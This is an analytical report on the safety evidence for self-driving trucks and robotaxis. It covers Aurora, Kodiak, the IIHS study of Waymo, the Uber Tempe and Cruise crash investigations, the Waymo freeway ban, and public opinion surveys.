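| January 2026 | 250,000 | above 12 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | above 8.1 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | above 6.8 |

American trucks with human drivers have about 1.6 reported crashes per million miles. The largest total, 440,000 miles without a crash, therefore rules out only a system with more than about four times that crash rate. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 49% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a fleet with twice their crash rate a 24% chance.

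Even these limits favor Aurora, because the human rate includes crashes that other road users caused, while Aurora counted only those it attributed to its own system. A fair comparison would use only the crashes that truck drivers cause. If truck drivers caused half of the crashes, or 0.8 per million miles, Aurora would need about 3.75 million miles without an attributed crash, instead of about 2 million, to show that it was no worse.

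Aurora could reach such totals quickly with more trucks. It reported that the trucks it ran for Werner, a haulage company, averaged more than 4,000 miles a week each. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover 2 million miles in two and a half weeks, but would need about four years to cover the 170 million miles required for a similar test on fatal crashes. In late July 2026 Aurora had 25 trucks in operation and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year.

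A handful of those 25 were new International trucks, which Aurora had bought to run without observers. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) had given the second quarter of 2026 as the date for taking people out of the cab, and the new trucks started work in July. Aurora therefore drove almost all of the 440,000 miles before it had trucks meant to run with nobody on board.

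In spring 2026 Aurora was preparing software for heavier rain and for the full range of roadworks on its highway routes. This extension was important because Otto's truck had also had difficulty with roadworks, but miles driven in clear weather on open road provide little evidence of how the software will handle either condition.

At the end of March, Aurora approved driverless operation between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. Even 25 trucks each driving 4,000 miles a week on that route would have covered only 600,000 miles in that time, so the decision must have rested mainly on engineering evidence that the system would behave on the new road as it had on the old ones.

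### Kodiak and the "93% complete" safety case

Kodiak has used trucks with nobody in the cab since December 2024. They work for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, and do not carry long-haul freight. *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that 37 trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of September 2026, and describes the operation as low-speed.

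Those hours are evidence that the trucks can do useful work without a driver, but calculating a crash rate per mile would also require the trucks' average speed. At 15 miles an hour they would have covered 870,000 miles, and at 30 miles an hour twice that. Either way, the miles would be of limited use for judging a truck at highway speed.

Kodiak chose the 219-mile route between Dallas and Houston for its first driverless highway service. It had driven more than 3.5 million automated miles there with safety drivers since 2019, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). That is more than enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human truck drivers, but the safety drivers will have prevented some crashes. In August 2026 the company began daily runs with the hardware and software it meant to use without a driver. An observer remained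 in the cab and, according to Kodiak, did not have to take control.

In September Kodiak AI (2026) announced that its readiness for this service had reached 93%. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) explains that this figure was the share of claims and supporting evidence in its safety case that the company considered "materially complete". The share had been 84% in February.

The percentage measures how much of the work is done, not the chance that a trip will be safe. If a safety case has 100 claims and 93 are finished, the other seven might concern minor paperwork or whether the truck can stop after its main computer fails. Kodiak described the remaining work as mostly final verification and validation, which means checking that the finished system meets its requirements and works in the conditions it was built for. These checks can also show that claims that looked finished need more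 work.

The measure is still more useful than a launch date alone, because Kodiak also committed to waiting until the whole safety case was complete. By the end of October, it had reached 99%. Its weakness is that Kodiak decides when each claim counts as complete, and no outside body has to agree. On 1 December, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the company as nearing its first driverless highway run.

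### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

Robotaxis have produced far more evidence than trucks. The best independent analysis is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (July 2026). Its main difficulty was counting crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report almost any contact, including a scraped undercarriage in a car park, whereas people report only some of their crashes to the police.

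The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, because companies filed updates and because both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736 crashes.

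Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled them.

They judged that people would have reported 80 of the crashes and might have reported another 79. Together these 159 crashes made up 22% of the total. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, and 64 of those 89 happened with no driver in the car.

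The researchers checked their subjective judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so the judgements were not arbitrary.

The researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. They left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

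The size of the gap depends heavily on the filtering. The 736 crashes included 372 with a driverless Waymo, or about 7.4 per million miles. Without the filter, the study would have compared all 372 with only the human crashes reported to police, and Waymo would have seemed to crash far more often than people. A federal estimate cited in the study suggests that more than half of human crashes are never reported to police.

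Only a large error would reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. They would have reached that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded as too minor. The researchers also counted every doubtful case against Waymo. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

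### Differences between cities

The comparison varied a good deal by city. The table also shows how many crashes Waymo's cars would have had at the local human rate.

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
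| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 2 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is close to meaningless, because one fewer crash would have turned it into a large advantage for Waymo. IIHS gives the difference there as 4% in its summary, apparently because of rounding.

San Francisco is more interesting because Waymo drove a lot there and had a smaller advantage. The figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo kept roughly to the city itself, where the streets are denser and have more crashes. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of an automated service that expanded in San Francisco. After its commercial launch, the service drove in places where the human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. All five researchers work for Waymo, but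 their explanation is reasonable, and it suggests the real gap in San Francisco was wider than 35%.

In Phoenix the bias may be in the opposite direction. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its crash rate for human drivers probably includes more minor crashes.

Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while a large share of the human miles came from Los Angeles. This difference did not distort the overall figure. Adding up the expected crashes city by city gives 192, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

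### Injuries, deaths and crash types

Waymo's cars were in 14 crashes with a known injury, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% lower than the rate of 1.49 for human drivers. Seven more crashes had an unknown outcome, and if all seven had injured someone, the rate would have been about 72% lower.

Part of this reduction comes from cars being empty, not from better driving. A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had someone on board. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company's cars still drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger.

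Teoh and his co-authors point out that having fewer people at risk may still be a public benefit. That benefit would be smaller if robotaxis added traffic. The 68% reduction in all crashes is the better measure of how well the cars drive, because it depends less on how many people were inside.

No one died in a reported crash involving any company's automated cars during the study period. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate in these areas, they would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

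The types of crash are more informative. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below the rate for human drivers. Other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to support any conclusion. The true rate could be anything from about 60% lower to nearly four times higher than the human rate.

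### Waymo's own figures and Missy Cummings's criticism

Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times the distance of the IIHS study. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo was adding 50 million miles a quarter (as much as the whole IIHS study) and that its advantage had not shrunk as it grew.

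The 82% is close to the IIHS figure of 81%, which makes both more believable. The two figures are not fully independent, because IIHS also had to rely on the mileage that Waymo published and the periods overlap. But IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count and how to measure human driving, the choices that would give a company the most freedom to flatter its record.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who once advised NHTSA on safety, has been more sceptical. In *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), she examined the early record of the Californian fleets and concluded that they were not yet outperforming human drivers on non-fatal crashes. She has also drawn attention to automated cars that brake for no good reason, causing the driver behind to hit them.

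Her conclusion about crash rates applies to an earlier period and to more than one company. About 40 million of the 50 million miles in the IIHS study date from 2024, and Waymo has driven several times as far since. The later evidence is much stronger for Waymo in the cities studied.

Cummings's point about braking is still important. When a car is hit from behind, the police usually blame the driver who hit it, so a company can say its car was not at fault even if a human driver would not have stopped there. In the IIHS study, automated cars from all companies were the striking vehicle in 6% of rear-end crashes, but the researchers thought they were, or might have been, the main cause in 13%. A record that includes only the collisions "attributed" to the system could miss some crashes in which the automated car was hit but may have been the main cause. The 68% figure counts every serious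 crash, so it is a better answer to Cummings than any argument about blame.

### Why the results do not carry over to trucks

None of the 50 million miles in the IIHS study were on interstates or freeways, where long-haul trucks do most of their driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, and none happened where the limit was above 45. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the roads where Aurora and Kodiak operate.

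Speed and mass also change the task. A loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound car. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the truck at 65 miles an hour carries roughly 100 times as much energy as the car at 25. The truck does more harm in a crash and takes much longer to stop, so it must recognise obstacles from much farther away. Aurora's new lidar has a range of one kilometre, which the company says can give the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. A robotaxi's success at spotting a cyclist across a junction is not evidence that a truck can identify a dark trailer a kilometre away.

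Automated trucks also have to improve on a lower human crash rate. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison, who included drunk and distracted motorists on city streets, had about four crashes per million miles, compared with 1.6 for trucks on all roads. If an automated truck crashed as often as Waymo's cars, its crash rate would be only about 20% lower than that of human truck drivers.

Waymo's results also do not apply to other robotaxis, which use different software and have different rules for when to drive. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver, nearly all in 2023, before it withdrew its cars after a pedestrian was injured. That would be twice the human rate if its cars had driven 5 million miles without a driver, but half the human rate if they had driven 20 million. The federal data cannot show which is closer to the truth, because the Standing General Order does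 not cover mileage. Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had released both its crash data and detailed mileage.

The federal database has other gaps. Companies can redact the description of a crash, sometimes completely. The reports do not distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only sends it guidance. Their injury categories differ from those the police use. The reporting threshold also changed in June 2025, so a later fall in reports would not by itself mean fewer crashes.

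Reading every description, as the IIHS researchers did, will not remain practical. At its 2021–2024 crash rate, Waymo alone would now have about 64 police-reportable crashes every quarter, as many as in the whole study, along with several hundred minor incidents to sort through. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Such a report from Aurora could show how many of its trucks' 440,000 miles were driven with an observer in the cab.

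## What happened when road tests went wrong?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate vehicles. The road was dry and had street lights. The car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, travelling at close to the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A blood test later found a high level of methamphetamine,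 which may have affected her judgement.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The system first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away from her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
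| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's path; a one-second delay in braking begins |
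| 0.2 | 41 | bicycle | in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | none recorded | the safety driver turns the wheel |

The car slowed a little before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken about two seconds from 44 mph. But the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on the usual behaviour of that type of object. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing by tracking a pedestrian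 continuously, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking. The system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or applying the brakes very abruptly. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second, without sounding an alarm, while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to act. Uber added this delay to prevent violent stops for hazards that did not exist. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

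That choice probably mattered a lot. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 18 mph. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to reach full force.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulations assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also found that the standard car would stop or slow sharply. Uber's test car was therefore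 probably more dangerous in this situation than the standard Volvo.

All of this was within the conditions in which Uber chose to test. The company allowed night driving on city streets at up to 45 mph. Its safety drivers routinely met people crossing between junctions, and it used moving dummies to train them for this. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Until November 2017 the company gave passengers free rides in its test cars, but a passenger on an uneventful ride could not have discovered that the software made no allowance for jaywalking.

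### Why the safety driver did not prevent it

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. A camera in the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up only one second before it.

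An attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to see her and start to react. The road was brighter than it looks in the car's video, where she emerges from darkness only two seconds before the impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the scene could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

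The driver broke Uber's rules by watching television at the wheel, but the problem went beyond one employee's misconduct. She had completed three weeks of training, had driven the loop in automated mode 73 times and had received a performance award. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks of camera footage caught 18 safety drivers using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's footage before the crash.

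Research on supervising machines suggests better rules would not have been enough. The NTSB cites studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation in which people became worse at noticing a machine's failures when failures were rare. The agency calls this "automation complacency" and concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

A company therefore cannot assume that better software makes its tests safer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the software so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who now has almost nothing to do, misses 10% of them, one still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles.

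In Tempe, each safeguard also depended on the other. The software delayed braking for a second, partly to give the safety driver time to respond, while the safety driver behaved as if the software needed no supervision.

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

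A second person might notice a hazard that the safety driver misses. If each missed one hazard in ten and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. The joint figure is higher in practice because their lapses are related: both may be tired, or each may assume that the other is watching. A second person may help more by discouraging distraction, since few people would stream a television programme beside a colleague. The NTSB similarly called the second person a reminder of the safety driver's responsibilities.

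This case supports camera monitoring even more clearly. After the crash, Uber installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The 26.5-second glance would have set it off more than 20 minutes before Herzberg died. However, a camera cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it.

Even an alert crew may not have time to correct a sudden steering fault at highway speed. TuSimple's truck had a safety driver and an engineer on board when it suddenly turned into a barrier in 2022. A crew can help most with a hazard that develops over several seconds, such as a pedestrian crossing a wide road.

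### Responsibility and consequences

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

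Arizona had allowed such tests since 2015 without asking companies to apply. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor issued an order that required companies testing with nobody on board to declare in writing that they met a few basic conditions. Companies with a safety driver in the car did not have to submit anything, so Uber had not.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, the state had not changed its testing requirements, so other companies could still test as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage crash risks and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, acted sooner. In July 2018 it issued guidance asking companies to use a second person or give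 drivers extra training for tests above 25 mph.

Uber stopped automated testing everywhere the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. It resumed testing in December with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had set up a safety department and removed the one-second delay, and it kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division over to Aurora.

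Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Only the driver was held criminally responsible, although the NTSB had found that Uber's decisions contributed to the death.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

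On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, seriously injured a woman. Cruise was already carrying paying passengers in its driverless cars by then. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The woman was crossing against a signal and got stuck in the middle of the road, in front of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan in the lane beside the Cruise car hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived.

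The car had tracked the woman as she crossed its lane and had calculated that her path might meet the Nissan's, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her. It would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her, though few human drivers could have reacted that quickly.

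The dragging is harder to excuse. The software misclassified the collision as an impact to the car's side and followed its plan for minor collisions, which was to leave the traffic lane. The woman's feet and lower legs were in one camera's view throughout. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if wheel slip had not triggered a stop. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

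Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The argument is convincing for the dragging, because anyone in the seat would have felt the impact and had several seconds to brake. The Tempe research does not contradict this, since noticing that a car has just run someone over is much easier than staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. The argument is less convincing for the first collision, although Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have slowed down when they saw the woman stranded.

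Koopman also suggests keeping the car still after a collision until a remote worker has checked the scene, which doesn't require a driver on board. Cruise may have had a reason to avoid this, since the city had criticised its stopped cars for blocking traffic. Pulling over quickly can be the worst response when someone is under the car, even though it looks competent in a demonstration.

### What Cruise told the regulators

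By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The fullest account of what they told others is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or supplied | Whether Cruise mentioned the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | a video that ended before the dragging | no |
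| California DMV | probably the full video, over a poor internet connection | not at the first meeting |
| NHTSA | the full video over a poor connection, and a copy within hours | not at the first meeting or in the one-day and ten-day written reports |
| California Public Utilities Commission | a phone call, then the full video 16 days later | no; its written answers mentioned only the pull-over |
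| City police, fire and transport officials | the full video, several times | yes, after an official asked |

The first news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, so the company had a legitimate complaint. But its executives were so intent on correcting this that they gave reporters another incomplete account. They planned to let the full video "speak for itself" in meetings with regulators. Cruise confirmed to city officials that the car had moved with the woman underneath it only after they asked.

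Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired, found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm did not interview the regulators. A poor connection also cannot explain the omissions from the written reports. Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

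The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, and accused the company of withholding information about the car's pull-over manoeuvre. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

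On its own, the software fault might have led to a recall and a shorter interruption. The omissions did more damage because regulators rely on companies for most of what they know about a crash, including the video. Cruise had chosen what reporters saw, much as a company does in a demonstration, but the seconds it left out contained the most important evidence.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway

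On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, without waiting for an injury. Six days earlier, three of the cars had "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department called the cars' operation on freeways "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that a widely shared video had shown a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

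Fortune reported that month that, according to Waymo, no collisions or injuries had resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, although the order applied only in California, and continued its city-street service. It had been offering freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

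In May, a passenger had already described a Waymo driving through cones and around construction trucks at highway speed with police behind it, as SFist (2026) reported, and Waymo had paused freeway trips then too. Earlier in the year, it had also recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 drove into highway work zones, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. The November incidents suggest that its corrections were incomplete.

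Earlier self-driving vehicles had also struggled with roadworks, but they had someone on board who could take over, whereas a passenger in a Waymo can't steer it out of a closed lane.

This failure doesn't contradict Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. A car that drives through a work zone clearly endangers workers on foot, but if it hits no one, its miles count as crash-free.

The DMV's order against Waymo was narrower than its suspension of Cruise, which stopped all of that company's driverless driving in the state. The order will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The best evidence that Waymo has corrected them would come from staged closures with cones, workers' vehicles and police traffic stops, along with a record of every real closure the cars encounter.

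## What does the public think, and do demonstrations change it?

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, and 5% said they had ridden in one.

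A freight truck carries no passengers, so a demonstration like the beer run has little bearing on people's willingness to ride in self-driving vehicles. It matters more for whether people accept sharing the road with self-driving trucks and how strictly they want governments to regulate them.

### Riding, sharing the road and regulation

In May, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens how safe they would feel in the same situations with and without driverless cars (*Driverless Cars*, 2026).

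| Situation | Would feel unsafe with driverless cars | Would feel unsafe without them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% |
| Pedestrian in a city | 62% | 26% |
| Driver in a city | 58% | 21% |

Taking the driver away raises the share of people who feel uneasy by 49 percentage points for passengers, and by 36 or 37 for pedestrians and other drivers. The first column shows about the same level of unease in all three situations, but the increase is smaller for pedestrians and other drivers because many of them already feel unsafe around human drivers.

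YouGov also asked which is currently safer to ride in, and 65% of respondents chose a car driven by an average person, while 7% chose a driverless car. The IIHS researchers found the opposite for Waymo. YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, so the answers don't necessarily contradict that finding, but few people seem to know about Waymo's record or to believe it.

Most respondents (71%) wanted more regulation, and 6% wanted less. When YouGov asked people about allowing driverless taxis in their own town, 51% were opposed and 31% were in favour. The gap between 71% and 51% suggests that many people who want stricter rules would not ban the cars.

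Attitudes in other countries are broadly similar. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car in 2024. The Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable than most, and Filipinos were the least comfortable. But most of the variation in attitudes to AI was between people in the same country, and differences between countries explained only about 5 to 7% of it.

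Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They feared job losses most, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). An Opinium poll for the launch of Britain's Institute for Driverless Transport found that a third of adults saw no benefits in driverless cars, while 52% could name at least one.

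### Driverless trucks

Surveys about trucks are rarer, and campaigners paid for most of the recent ones. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, polled 600 likely voters in Illinois through an online panel. Of those polled, 78% opposed allowing driverless heavy trucks on the state's roads, while almost two-thirds opposed allowing any driverless vehicles (Miller, 2026, *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*).

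A poll for the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) is more informative because it also covered trucks with drivers. In March 2026, 2,023 US adults said how concerned they were about sharing the road with three kinds of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Concerned | "Very concerned" |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 81% | 42% |
| Large, heavy tractor-trailers | 83% | 39% |
| Driverless tractor-trailers and delivery trucks | 85% | 54% |

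Almost as many people worry about ordinary big trucks as about driverless ones, but the share who are "very concerned" is 15 points higher for driverless trucks. A successful demonstration could at best remove that extra concern, because people would still worry about driving beside an 80,000-pound vehicle.

Nobody seems to have measured opinion about driverless trucks just before and just after the beer run. The closest figure comes from a Pew survey in May 2017, seven months later, in which 11% of U.S. adults said they would feel very safe sharing the road with driverless freight trucks (Statista, *Percentage of U.S. adults who would feel safe sharing the road*, 2017). Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether the run had any effect, but if it did reassure people, most still had doubts.

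### Who commissioned the poll

In FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), published in June, only 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe. The headline was nevertheless that Texans support the vehicles but want stronger safety standards. Between 80% and 83% of respondents wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and 72% to 79% supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions.

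The poll's sponsor, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), campaigns for stricter rules and describes itself as a road-safety organisation led by scientists, engineers and policy experts. FOX 4 did not give the number of people polled or the exact questions, so the percentages need some caution. Between 60% and 73% agreed with one item, which FOX 4 paraphrased as saying that Tesla should lose its robotaxi authorisation until it can show that the programme is safe. That wording encourages agreement, because anyone who disagrees seems to be saying that Tesla need not show its service is safe.

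How a sponsor presents the answers matters too. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety reported that 76% of its respondents supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, or 92% "among those with a stated position". The second figure is higher because it leaves out the roughly one in six respondents who had no opinion.

Even so, YouGov also found public demand for regulation. Its 71% figure comes from a plainer question than those in the campaigners' polls, and respondents could choose "less regulated" as an answer.

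### Ten years of AAA surveys

The American motor club AAA has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. This is the longest series of figures available, but not all of the figures are comparable with each other.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Afraid, as a share of those not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 75% | – | – | – |
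| March 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| January 2018 | 63% | – | – | – |
| May 2018 | 73% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

Among people who gave a definite answer (the last column), opinion in 2025 was almost the same as in 2017. The second column shows fear falling from 78% to 61%, but the share who were unsure rose from 4% in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), to 26% in 2025, according to InsideEVs. A change that large probably has more to do with how AAA offered the answers than with people becoming less certain. Leaving out unsure people assumes that they would have split like everyone else, which may not be true, but the share who would trust the vehicle also fell, from 19% to 13%.

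The description of the vehicle may also have changed. In 2016, Automotive Fleet wrote about drivers letting a vehicle drive itself with them inside. In 2025, AAA Idaho wrote about a vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel, which a nervous passenger could not take over.

No change in the series can be tied to a demonstration. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that the first survey after the beer run found 78% afraid, which AAA called unchanged. AAA had reported 75% a year earlier, but the three-point difference could easily be chance. Either way, fear did not fall after a month in which both Otto's film and Tesla's video reached a wide audience. AAA asked about riding in a vehicle, so its survey could have missed a change in attitudes to trucks.

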